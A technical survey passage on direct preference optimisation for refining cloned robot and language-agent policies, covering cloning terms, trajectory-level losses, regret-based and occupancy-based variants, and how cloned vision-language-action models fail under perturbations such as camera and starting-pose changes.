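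With $N$ pairs, the performance gap between the resulting policy and any better policy that the data cover well is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many pairs halve the gap. The guarantee assumes bounded rewards and exact optimisation. In the earlier coverage example, DPO alone allowed a policy that threw the block 90% of the time. The cloning term makes the chosen action as likely as possible, which leaves no probability for throwing.

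Adding a cloning term brought modest practical gains. When Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, the term kept the chosen responses clearly more likely than DPO alone did. GPT-4 preferred the answers from models trained with the term to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, but with 150 prompts per model, chance could explain both leads. In the refusal experiment, a cloning term prevented the collapse but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

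The added cloning loss protects only the behaviour it is applied to. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that it can't always preserve the optimal clone in their earlier example. There, one unlucky judgement marks the best action as rejected, so the loss raises the probabilities of the other actions only.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found a similar limit in practice. He refined a language model with 4 billion parameters on 549 pairs about company filings, using a cloning term with weight 0.5 and eight random seeds. The chosen responses kept their probability, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less probable. Yet accuracy fell by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories, a task the pairs did not include. They also left out fact extraction from filings, which hardly suffered, so absence from the pairs doesn't fully explain the drop. Yuan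 did not train a version without the cloning term, so it is unclear how much damage the term prevented. For a robot, a sensible precaution is to apply the term to the original demonstrations as well, since these cover the whole task.

### The first step is more cloning

Suppose developers take demonstrated actions as chosen and sample the rejected ones from the clone itself. At the start of training, the policy still equals the reference and every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the DPO gradient is

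$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)\big]$$

The rejected actions come from the current policy, so their average contribution is

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Only the chosen actions remain, and $\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{BC}}$. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) proves this for gradients with respect to the logits, where the cloning gradient is the clone's probabilities minus the expert's.

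In the three-action example from the start, the clone gives nudging, lowering and lifting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert always nudges. The cloning gradient is $(-0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$. With $\beta=1$, the sampled rejected action is nudging 60% of the time, which contributes nothing to the DPO gradient. It is lowering 30% of the time, which contributes $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and lifting 10% of the time, which contributes $(-0.5, 0, 0.5)$. The average DPO gradient is $(-0.2, 0.15, 0.05)$, half the cloning gradient.

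The first step of such a refinement is therefore, on average, a smaller step of the earlier cloning. If the refined policy outperforms the clone, some of the gain may come from this extra cloning, so a fair test has to include a clone trained for equally long. Adding a cloning term to the loss increases the overlap. Chen and Yuille use $\beta=0.008$ and a cloning weight of 0.5, so in this idealised setting the DPO term supplies less than 1% of the first step.

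The match breaks down once the policy has changed, because the weights then differ from pair to pair and the stored rejected actions are no longer typical of the current policy. Fresh samples and a very small $\beta$ would make the match last longer.

It also fails from the start if developers select the rejected actions. Chen and Yuille's method samples four actions, discards those that match the expert's and uses the most likely of the rest as the rejected action. In the example, lowering would be the rejected action in 87% of pairs. These pairs push lowering down about seven times as hard as lifting, compared with three times for cloning. The first step still moves the policy towards the expert, but it concentrates on the mistake the clone is most likely to make. This selection is one way the preference loss can add to cloning, and in their experiments it improved on cloning alone.

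### Demonstrations against the model's own output

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which starts from a cloned language model and has it answer the prompts in its own training data. In each pair, the human answer is always chosen and the model's is always rejected, so no judge is needed. SPIN uses the DPO loss, but after each round the refined model becomes both the new reference and the source of new rejected answers.

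If training reached the exact optimum, each round would give

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. With $\beta=1$, one round would reproduce the demonstrators. With $\beta=2$, it would go part of the way: if the demonstrators choose the three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the clone would move from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.79, 0.13 and 0.08. Once the model matches the demonstrators, its answers are indistinguishable from theirs and training stops.

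SPIN has the same target as cloning but performed better in practice. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on about 200,000 dialogues, and reused 50,000 of the prompts. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further cloning on the full data added less than one point. The first round roughly matched DPO with 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, and the second surpassed it. Since the first gradient step is only scaled-down cloning, the advantage probably arises later in each round, when the gradients of the two losses point in different directions.

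SPIN still cannot train a policy to exceed the demonstrators' skill, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It also treats every departure from a demonstration as a mistake. If the cloned arm finds an equally good path to the tower, SPIN still labels that path as rejected, whereas a human judge could have called the two paths a tie.

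## Preference losses for sequences of actions

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for a single decision, where a judge compares two responses to the same prompt. A robot arm makes hundreds of decisions in one task. Two attempts that begin identically soon reach different situations, so most of their actions can no longer be paired as responses to the same situation. A judge who watches both attempts can usually say which went better, but that judgement covers hundreds of actions at once.

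### Treating a trajectory as one action

The simplest approach is to treat a whole trajectory as one long response. Write the trajectory as $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T)$, and let $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ be the chance that action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ leads to situation $s_{t+1}$. A policy $\pi$ then produces the trajectory with probability

$$p_\pi(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

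Engineers rarely know $P$. But the chance that a block slips under a certain push is the same whichever policy chose the push. These factors therefore cancel when we divide by the reference policy's probability for the same trajectory:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, put this sum into the DPO loss to refine a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a vision-language model that turns images and instructions into motor commands. With $w$ for the chosen trajectory and $l$ for the rejected one, both from the same starting situation, the loss is

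$$L_{\mathrm{traj}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)\right]$$

The loss weights every step of a trajectory equally. If a robot arm does everything right until step 80 of 100 and then lets go too early, the loss pushes down the probability of all 100 actions in that rejected trajectory, including the 79 good ones. If the chosen trajectory contains much the same good actions, the upward push on them largely cancels the downward push, provided the network treats similar camera images alike. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which derives the same loss for language-model agents, calls this supervision coarse. *STARE-VLA* (2025) makes the same criticism for robots and compares trajectories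 stage by stage instead.

Comparing single steps of two trajectories also causes problems. *RTPO* (2026) points out that attempts at the same task can reach very different situations by a given step, so their results depend on everything around that step as well as the quality of the action. Steps also don't line up when trajectories differ in length. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) pads trajectories with empty steps to align them, and has to suppress these steps in the loss because they carry no preference. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the trajectory-level loss outperformed step-wise DPO.

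### The normalising constant at later states

If a whole trajectory is treated as one action, its normalising constant depends only on the starting situation, so it cancels. But the formula for the best policy assumes that the policy can freely set the probability of every response, which for trajectories would include how often the block slips. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that a policy can only produce trajectories that its environment allows, and therefore assumes that running the same code always gives the same output.

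To see what goes wrong without that assumption, we have to go step by step. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$ if the policy acts optimally from then on, minus the KL penalties for the later steps. The formula for the best policy holds in each situation with $Q$ in place of the reward, so

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log Z(s)$$

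$V(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$. Summing over a trajectory introduces one such term for each situation. The two trajectories start in the same situation, so $V(s_1)$ cancels. By step 90, however, the block may be on the tower in one trajectory and on the floor in the other, and these situations have different values.

The later value terms can still cancel within each trajectory. If every action has a deterministic outcome, then $Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})$, and the implicit reward for step $t$ is $r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. When these rewards are summed over the trajectory, each later value is added once and subtracted once. The only value term left is $V(s_1)$, and the trajectory-level loss is exact.

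Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what remains when outcomes are random:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=V(s_1)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better each new situation was than expected. The trajectory-level loss leaves it out, which can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose lowering the block slowly always works. Lowering it fast saves time and earns a reward 1 higher in 80% of attempts, but in the other 20% the block breaks and the reward is 10 lower. On average, fast lowering is worse by 1.2. With $\beta=1$, the best policy's odds of lowering the block fast rather than slowly are 0.3 times the reference policy's odds.

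Now suppose a judge compares finished attempts, and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The judge prefers the fast attempt 73% of the time when the block survives and almost never when it breaks, or about 58% of the time overall. To match that overall rate, the trajectory-level loss multiplies the ratio of the probability of fast lowering to that of slow lowering by 1.4. More data would not help, because the judge counts a broken block as one lost comparison, however serious the damage is.

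Xiong and colleagues trained language models that solve mathematics problems by writing code. The interpreter's output depends only on the code, so the luck term is zero. The loss skips the interpreter's tokens, since the policy did not choose them. If a person or another model replies instead, the loss becomes biased. The researchers suggest training a separate value network to estimate the missing term, but acknowledge that this blurs the distinction between DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning.

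### Reading a language model as a value function

Text generation is the clearest case of deterministic outcomes, because adding a token to the text so far can give only one result. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use this property in *From r to Q* to apply the step-by-step analysis to single tokens. They show that a language model's logits are the optimal $Q$-values for some reward that includes closeness to the reference model. DPO adjusts the model so that this reward agrees with the recorded preferences.

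On this reading, the model can learn about individual tokens from a judgement about a whole response. Each token's implicit reward estimates how much better or worse it was than the alternatives at that point. The researchers took a correct summary of a forum post about a job offer and introduced two errors, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. A DPO-trained model gave the wrong tokens low implicit rewards and the other tokens about the same rewards as in the correct summary. The researchers present this as a qualitative observation and do not measure how reliably it happens. They also note that the reading does not hold in general for continuous actions, so there is less reason to expect the same result for motor commands.

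### Preferences that reflect regret

The fast-lowering example went wrong because the judge looked at results. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) assumes instead that people judge decisions. Its model replaces the sum of rewards with regret, which measures how far each action falls short of what the best policy would achieve from the same situation. For example, the arm might fail to reach the block in two short clips but move towards it in one. If only reaching the block earns a reward, both clips score zero, and a judge who adds up rewards has to choose at random. A judge who compares regret prefers the clip in which the arm moves towards the block.

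The negative of regret is the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The step-by-step formula already equates this with the log-ratio between the best policy and the reference. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(\tau^w\succ\tau^l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)$$

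where the discount $\gamma$, a number up to 1, makes later steps count less. No normalising constant appears, so the two clips need not start in the same situation and outcomes may be random. (The main version of the method rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference, and uses plain log-probabilities.)

With $\gamma=1$, this gives exactly the trajectory-level loss of Zhang and colleagues. Whether that loss is correct in an unpredictable environment therefore depends on how the judge compares attempts. A judge who compared them by regret would prefer fast lowering only 23% of the time, even in attempts where the block survived, and minimising the loss would then give the best policy. An automatic check of task success can't assess regret, because it measures only the result.

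Hejna and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sums of rewards describe human preferences poorly. Most of their tests used artificial labels computed from regret, so the assumption that preferences follow regret was true by construction. Their method was far ahead on one of four small sets of real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots, and far behind on another. They suspect that the person who labelled the set where it fell behind had followed fixed rules instead of judging regret.

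Like DPO, the method has a weakness in handling behaviour that no pair contains. To counter this, it multiplies the rejected sum by a number $\lambda$ below 1. Suppose judges are evenly split between two actions and a third never appears. In the version without a reference, with $\lambda=0.5$ and both other coefficients at 1, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a loss of 0.88 on each pair, while 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1.43. Without $\lambda$, the two losses would be equal. The researchers normally cloned all the recorded behaviour first, which improved the final policy on some tasks and made it worse on others.

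### Penalising where the policy goes

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) change the penalty instead of the judge. They argue that ordinary DPO cannot be used for tasks with several steps because of the normalising constants at later states. This claim is too strong when outcomes are certain, since the constants then cancel within each trajectory, but it is a fair objection when outcomes are random.

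Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in where the policy goes as well as in what it does there. The occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of a policy's steps at which it is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. DMPO's objective uses the KL divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference. The hope is that this reduces compounding error by favouring actions that lead back to familiar situations. The best occupancy measure is

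$$d^*(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z$ is now the same for all situations. Each step of a trajectory contributes $\beta\log Z$ to the total reward, so longer trajectories accumulate more of it. Dividing the total by $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$ makes this contribution equal for trajectories of every length, so it cancels when the rejected trajectory's reward is subtracted from the chosen one's.

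The last step expresses the occupancy measure through the policy. A language agent's situation includes its whole history, so only one path leads to it. The ratio $d^{\pi_\theta}/d^{\mathrm{ref}}$ at any step is then the product of the action-probability ratios up to that step. The first action affects the terms for all steps and the last action only its own. Counting from $t=0$, each log-ratio in the trajectory-level loss gets the weight

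$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

The table compares the weights for three steps and a discount of 0.9.

| Loss | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Exact only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level DPO, outcome labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | Outcomes are certain |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Judges compare regret |
| DMPO | 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 | A policy can reach the ideal occupancy |

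DMPO's condition often fails. Suppose a task has two steps, gripping a block and releasing it, with a reward of 0 for gripping and 1 for releasing. Without discounting, the reference policy spends half its steps on each. With $\beta=1$, the ideal occupancy measure is 27% gripping and 73% releasing, but an arm can't release a block more often than it grips one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal may be unattainable and say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general for such environments. They offer DMPO as a good approximation, and it beat DPO in most of their tests.

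In a 100-step trajectory with a discount of 0.9, the 23rd action has about a tenth of the first action's weight. This helps when the rejected trajectory degenerates into nonsense after an early mistake. But if an arm carries the block perfectly and then lets go too early, the policy would learn almost nothing from the failure, because the late mistake has so little weight.

### Where rejected behaviour comes from

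With these losses, a policy can learn only about situations that occur in the preference pairs. Demonstrations usually supply the chosen behaviour, but they contain no failures, so developers need another source of rejected behaviour.

| Source of rejected behaviour | Situations covered | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to actions | Recorded ones | The clone's typical mistakes |
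| Single actions sampled from the clone | Demonstrated ones | Everything that follows a mistake |
| Full rollouts of the clone | Those the clone reaches by itself, including after mistakes | A better action in the same situation |
| Actions just before a person took over | The approach to a failure | Failures that nobody noticed |

The easiest way to produce rejected actions is to add noise. For the DPO baseline in their robot experiments, Xia and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the commands that the clone predicted. The right amount is hard to choose. Robot arms tolerate small deviations, so if the noise is too small, acceptable actions are labelled as wrong. If it is too large, the result is wild movements that the clone would hardly ever make. This baseline performed worst of all the preference methods they compared, which they attribute to the lack of real errors.

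Sampling single actions from the clone gives realistic mistakes, each of which can be paired with the expert's action in the same situation. Chen and Yuille build their pairs this way. However, the agent never carries out the rejected action, so it can learn from these pairs how to avoid a first mistake but not how to recover from one.

Full rollouts do include what happens after a mistake. Shi and colleagues let cloned agents attempt the training tasks and paired each attempt with the expert's. Many attempts repeated the same action or contained meaningless words, and the agents learned more once the researchers had removed those attempts. The expert's trajectory never visits the situations the clone reaches after going off course, so the loss there only lowers the probability of the clone's actions. The squeezing effect may then move the freed probability to another of the clone's habitual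 actions.

Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking both trajectories from the policy, so a chosen rollout may contain a successful recovery. They score many rollouts of each task and pair each of the best $m$ with each of the worst $m$, so five of each give 25 pairs. The score combines task success, a cost for each stage and the policy's log-probability for the rollout. The log-probability term favours behaviour that is already likely under the policy. After each round of training, they collect new rollouts from the updated policy.

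In software, one can also restore a situation where the model has gone off course and try several actions from it, which is seldom possible with a physical robot. Xiong and colleagues describe methods for mathematics that keep the first part of a solution fixed and compare different next steps. Each pair contains both the mistake and an alternative, in a situation the model itself reached.

Human takeovers come closest to this on a real arm. Xia and colleagues mark the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable, which covers half a second at 20 commands per second, the rate of their real-world demonstrations. The person's correction shows how to recover from nearly the same situation. A fixed window is a crude guess because the mistake may have come earlier, and some actions within the window may have been fine. The person also steps in before the worst happens, so the data include blocks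 about to fall but seldom blocks on the floor.

### Policies without a simple action probability

All these losses need the probability of an action. Language models provide one for every token, and some vision-language-action models do the same by dividing the range of each motor command into numbered steps and treating the numbers as tokens. These probabilities don't account for the distance between commands, so if 10 millimetres is correct, the tokens for 9 and 90 are equally wrong. Xia and colleagues therefore convert tokens back into movements and use the distances between them to weight the examples. An undesirable action counts more if the policy's current command is still close to it.

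Diffusion policies do not directly output the probability of a motor command. They start from random noise $x_K$ and refine it in $K$ steps into a command $x_0, usually a chunk of several actions. Many different paths can lead to the same command, so its probability is an integral over all of them, which takes too much computation to evaluate. But each step samples from a normal distribution whose mean the network predicts, so the probability of each step is easy to calculate.

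Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, therefore apply DPO to the whole denoising path. They record the path behind each command and replace the log-ratio for the action with

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{k-1}\mid x_k,s)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{k-1}\mid x_k,s)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert x_{k-1}-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert x_{k-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

where $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the means predicted by the two networks and $\sigma_k$ is the fixed spread of that step. Training moves the policy's predictions closer to the chosen path than the reference's are, and further from the rejected one.

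The path's probability ratio only approximates the action's. *TeamFlowRL* (2026) proves, for a similar kind of policy, that the path ratio varies more than the action ratio but equals it when averaged over the paths leading to that action. DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio, and the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, so some error remains.

For whole trajectories, Vatsa and colleagues compare the chosen and rejected commands step by step, with a separate DPO term for each step. They assume that each step of the chosen trajectory is probably better than the matching step of the rejected one. After the first step, the two commands usually belong to different situations, so the normalising constants don't cancel within these terms. The method also needs a recorded denoising path for both trajectories. Human demonstrations don't have one, so they can't serve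 directly as the chosen trajectories.

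## What stability under perturbation means and why refinement might supply it

Preference losses adjust a policy in the situations that its preference pairs cover. A perturbation is a change that is absent from the demonstrations and often from the pairs too. Whether refinement can still help depends on what has changed, and researchers use "robust" to mean several quite different things.

### What can change

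| What changes | Example | Does the correct behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise and appearance | The camera image blurs, or the lamp is brighter | No |
| Starting position | The blue block stands 10 cm further left | Yes |
| A disturbance during the task | Somebody knocks the table as the arm descends | Yes, and the arm may need a move that nobody demonstrated |
| Wording or tool format | "Put the crimson cube on the blue one", or a search tool with a renamed field | The goal stays the same, but the output may need a new form |
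| The policy's own weights | Developers later train the policy on another task, or round its weights to save memory | No |

Changing the weights is a perturbation only in a loose sense, because it alters the policy and not the situation. The practical question is still whether good behaviour survives.

A policy's actions should stay the same when a lamp gets brighter but must change when a block is displaced. A training method that makes a policy less sensitive to its inputs can therefore improve performance under blur but worsen it when objects move.

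Stability also depends on when a perturbation occurs. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests for vision-language-action models, uses both static perturbations, which stay fixed throughout an attempt, and dynamic ones, which can change a third and two thirds of the way through. An arm that copes with a lamp that is dim from the start may not cope if the lamp dims as the gripper opens.

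### Noisy preference labels are a different problem

Several methods with "robust" in their names protect DPO against wrong labels in the preference data. Wrong labels affect training, whereas perturbations occur while the policy is acting, so a policy could learn perfectly despite wrong labels and still drop a block when someone moves a lamp.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss for labels that flip at a known rate, and its policies beat those of ordinary DPO. In practice, developers rarely know the rate. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start instead from an estimate $q$ of the probability that a judge prefers the first of two responses. They then train against the least favourable probability $p$ that satisfies

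$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho$$

where $\rho$ sets how far they distrust the estimate. If the policy's implicit reward already favours the first response, the least favourable value is $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. If it favours the second, the minus becomes a plus. (Values below 0 or above 1 are cut off.)

Suppose 80% of judges prefer a square grip to an edge grip, and $\rho=0.1$. Once the implicit reward favours the square grip, the method trains as if only 67% of judges preferred it. With $\beta=1$, ordinary DPO would multiply the ratio of square to edge grips by 4, while this method would multiply it by about 2. The method makes no difference for unanimous pairs, because $q(1-q)$ is then zero. Three judges who happen to agree can therefore cause the same overfitting as in ordinary DPO, unless developers smooth the labels first.

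Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with artificially corrupted preferences, and used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers with the chosen ones. When they reversed preferences with a probability of 60%, the best robust setting won 24.1% of comparisons and DPO won 21.8%. At 30%, DPO was slightly ahead. The differences were larger on a second task, in which the model wrote reward functions for a public health programme. With 30% corruption, the robust version's win rate was 63.9% and DPO's was 45.0%. With clean labels, the robust version did worse, at 35.3% compared with 55.0% for DPO.

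Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) pursue a goal closer to stability under perturbation in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They want a model to keep its performance on prompts unlike those in its training data, so in each batch they give extra weight to the examples it currently handles worst. This improved average performance on two unfamiliar test sets. But reweighting can only emphasise situations already in the data, so it cannot add a knocked table if no recording shows one.

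### How cloned robot policies fail

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks on which many cloned policies succeed more than 95% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2025) varied 40 of these tasks along seven axes. They generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most of the tested models solved, and kept 10,030 as a benchmark. The table gives four models' success rates before this filtering.

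| Axis | What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 97.1 | 97.5 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the main camera | 59.7 | 58.3 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Robot start | The arm's initial joint angles | 37.2 | 36.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Language | Longer, indirect or reworded instructions | 81.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 85.8 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
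| Background | Textures of the walls and table | 92.4 | 90.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog and distortion | 76.7 | 73.8 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a displaced target | 77.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Performance dropped most for all four models when the arm started in a pose that no demonstration had started from, even though the tasks and objects were the same. When the layout changed, most models performed fairly well with extra objects but much worse when the target itself moved, which suggests that they had learned where the target usually is.

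Some of the models tolerate bad lighting because they have a second camera on the wrist, whose close-up view stays much the same as the light changes. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three of these models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

The fairly small losses on the language axis are misleading, because a policy that never uses the instruction is also stable when somebody rewords it, and that kind of stability is undesirable. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object.

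Perturbations also do more damage in combination. When Fei and colleagues applied them to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, success was lower than independent effects would predict. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of their unperturbed performance 12 models retained, on a scale where 100 means no loss. The average was 16.5 with noisy motor commands and a changed starting pose, and 2.9 with eight simultaneous changes to the image, the scene and the control of the arm. Xiao and colleagues chose these combinations because they severely impaired two reference models, so everyday conditions should reduce performance less.

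### A higher score or a smaller gap

The robustness gap is performance in normal conditions minus performance under perturbation. Ranking policies by this gap can give a different order from ranking them by their perturbed scores. For example, a policy that always fails has a gap of zero. Under sensor noise, π0-FAST loses 9.7 points and OpenVLA-OFT loses 20.4, but OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds slightly more often, so it is probably the better choice for someone with a blurry camera.

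The share of performance retained has the same weakness. Of the 12 models that Xiao and colleagues tested, X-VLA retained the most with noisy commands and a changed starting pose, scoring 52.4 against 43.0 for π0.5. Without perturbation, though, X-VLA succeeded only 22.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for π0.5.

Training can even move the two scores in opposite directions. In *StellaVLA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot policy that receives a written description of a similar demonstration before it acts. Training the policy to describe its own movements as well raised normal success on LIBERO from 97.6% to 98.8%, but lowered success on LIBERO-Plus from 86.9% to 85.1%.

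Gaps measured on physical robots are often very uncertain. When the researchers changed the colour or type of the objects in two real tasks, the success rate fell by 5 percentage points for *StellaVLA*, 25 for a matched policy without the descriptions and 20 for π0.5. With 20 attempts per condition, those drops are one, five and four attempts.

### The case for refinement

We can set out the argument that DPO should make a cloned policy more stable as four premises:

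1. Cloned policies fail where demonstrations are missing.
2. Preference pairs show which errors the clone is likely to make.
3. A policy that learns to avoid an error in familiar situations will also avoid it in disturbed ones.
4. The frozen reference preserves what the clone already does well.

If all four premises hold, the refined policy keeps the clone's skills and makes fewer of its typical mistakes, including under perturbation. Each premise is partly true.

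The failures from unfamiliar starting poses fit the premise that demonstrations were missing. The ignored instructions fit it less well, because every demonstration came with an instruction. The task was usually clear from the scene alone, so the policy could ignore the instruction, and it still could if trained on preference pairs collected in the same scenes.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, offer a useful way to separate the sources of error. Let $J_\pi$ be the clone's total error, compared with what the expert would do, along the trajectories that the clone itself produces. Let $J_E$ be its error along the expert's trajectories. Then

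$$J_\pi=\underbrace{(J_\pi-J_E)}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{J_E}_{\text{loss}}$$

The loss is ordinary imitation error in demonstrated situations, and the shift is the extra error due to covariate shift. Preference pairs at demonstrated situations directly reduce only the loss. They may indirectly reduce the shift, because a policy that makes fewer errors leaves those situations less often, but they don't teach the policy what to do once it has left them.

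Preference pairs carry information about the clone's likely errors only if the rejected behaviour comes from the clone, and only for the situations where developers collected it. Even full rollouts of the clone recorded on an undisturbed table leave out the mistakes it makes only under perturbation.

RIPT-VLA may illustrate the problem. It refined OpenVLA-OFT with reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts, rewarding only success. The refined policy did slightly worse than OpenVLA-OFT on six of the seven axes. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded 97% of the time, and the method discards every starting situation in which all attempts have the same outcome, which left few failures to learn from. RIPT-VLA does not use DPO, but DPO on pairs of successful and failed attempts would face the same shortage.

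What a network learns in refinement is likely to carry over in part to disturbed situations, because it uses the same parameters everywhere. If the arm learns not to lower a block that hangs 1 cm off-centre, it will probably not lower one that hangs 1.2 cm off-centre either. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a robot planner's success on LIBERO-Plus from 66.7% to 72.2%, although the planner had not trained on the benchmark's perturbations.

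The DPO loss has no term that compares the policy's action for a sharp image with its action for a blurred one. Whether a preference learned on sharp images carries over to blurred ones depends on whether the network already represents the two alike. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can even teach a preference that reverses when the replies are paraphrased. A push that displaces the arm also changes which action is correct, and training the policy not to lower the arm early doesn't teach it which way to move the arm after a push.

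The reference can preserve only the competence that the clone has learned. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tests this by mixing poor film reviews into the cloning data while leaving the preference pairs unchanged. The resulting DPO policy earned clearly less reward than one that started from a good clone, until both had moved far from their references.

The demonstrations don't constrain the clone's behaviour in states they don't cover, so keeping the refined policy close to the clone there has no particular value. If the clone happens to behave well in such states, DPO has no direct way to preserve that behaviour, because it anchors the policy to the clone only on the preference pairs.

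### A task of a hundred steps

Suppose the arm needs 100 steps to build the tower, and each step has an independent 1% chance of a fatal error. The arm then succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. If refinement halves the error rate, the probability rises to $0.995^{100}$, about 61%.

Suppose somebody pushes the arm once in every attempt, into a situation that neither the demonstrations nor the pairs contain. If neither policy can recover, both always fail. The table also shows what happens if developers train the arm to recover from 80% of pushes.

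| Policy | Error per step | Success without a push | Success with a push | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1% | 36.6% | 0% | 36.6 |
| Refined clone | 0.5% | 60.6% | 0% | 60.6 |
| Clone with recovery training | 1% | 36.6% | 29.3% | 7.3 |
| Refined clone with recovery training | 0.5% | 60.6% | 48.5% | 12.1 |

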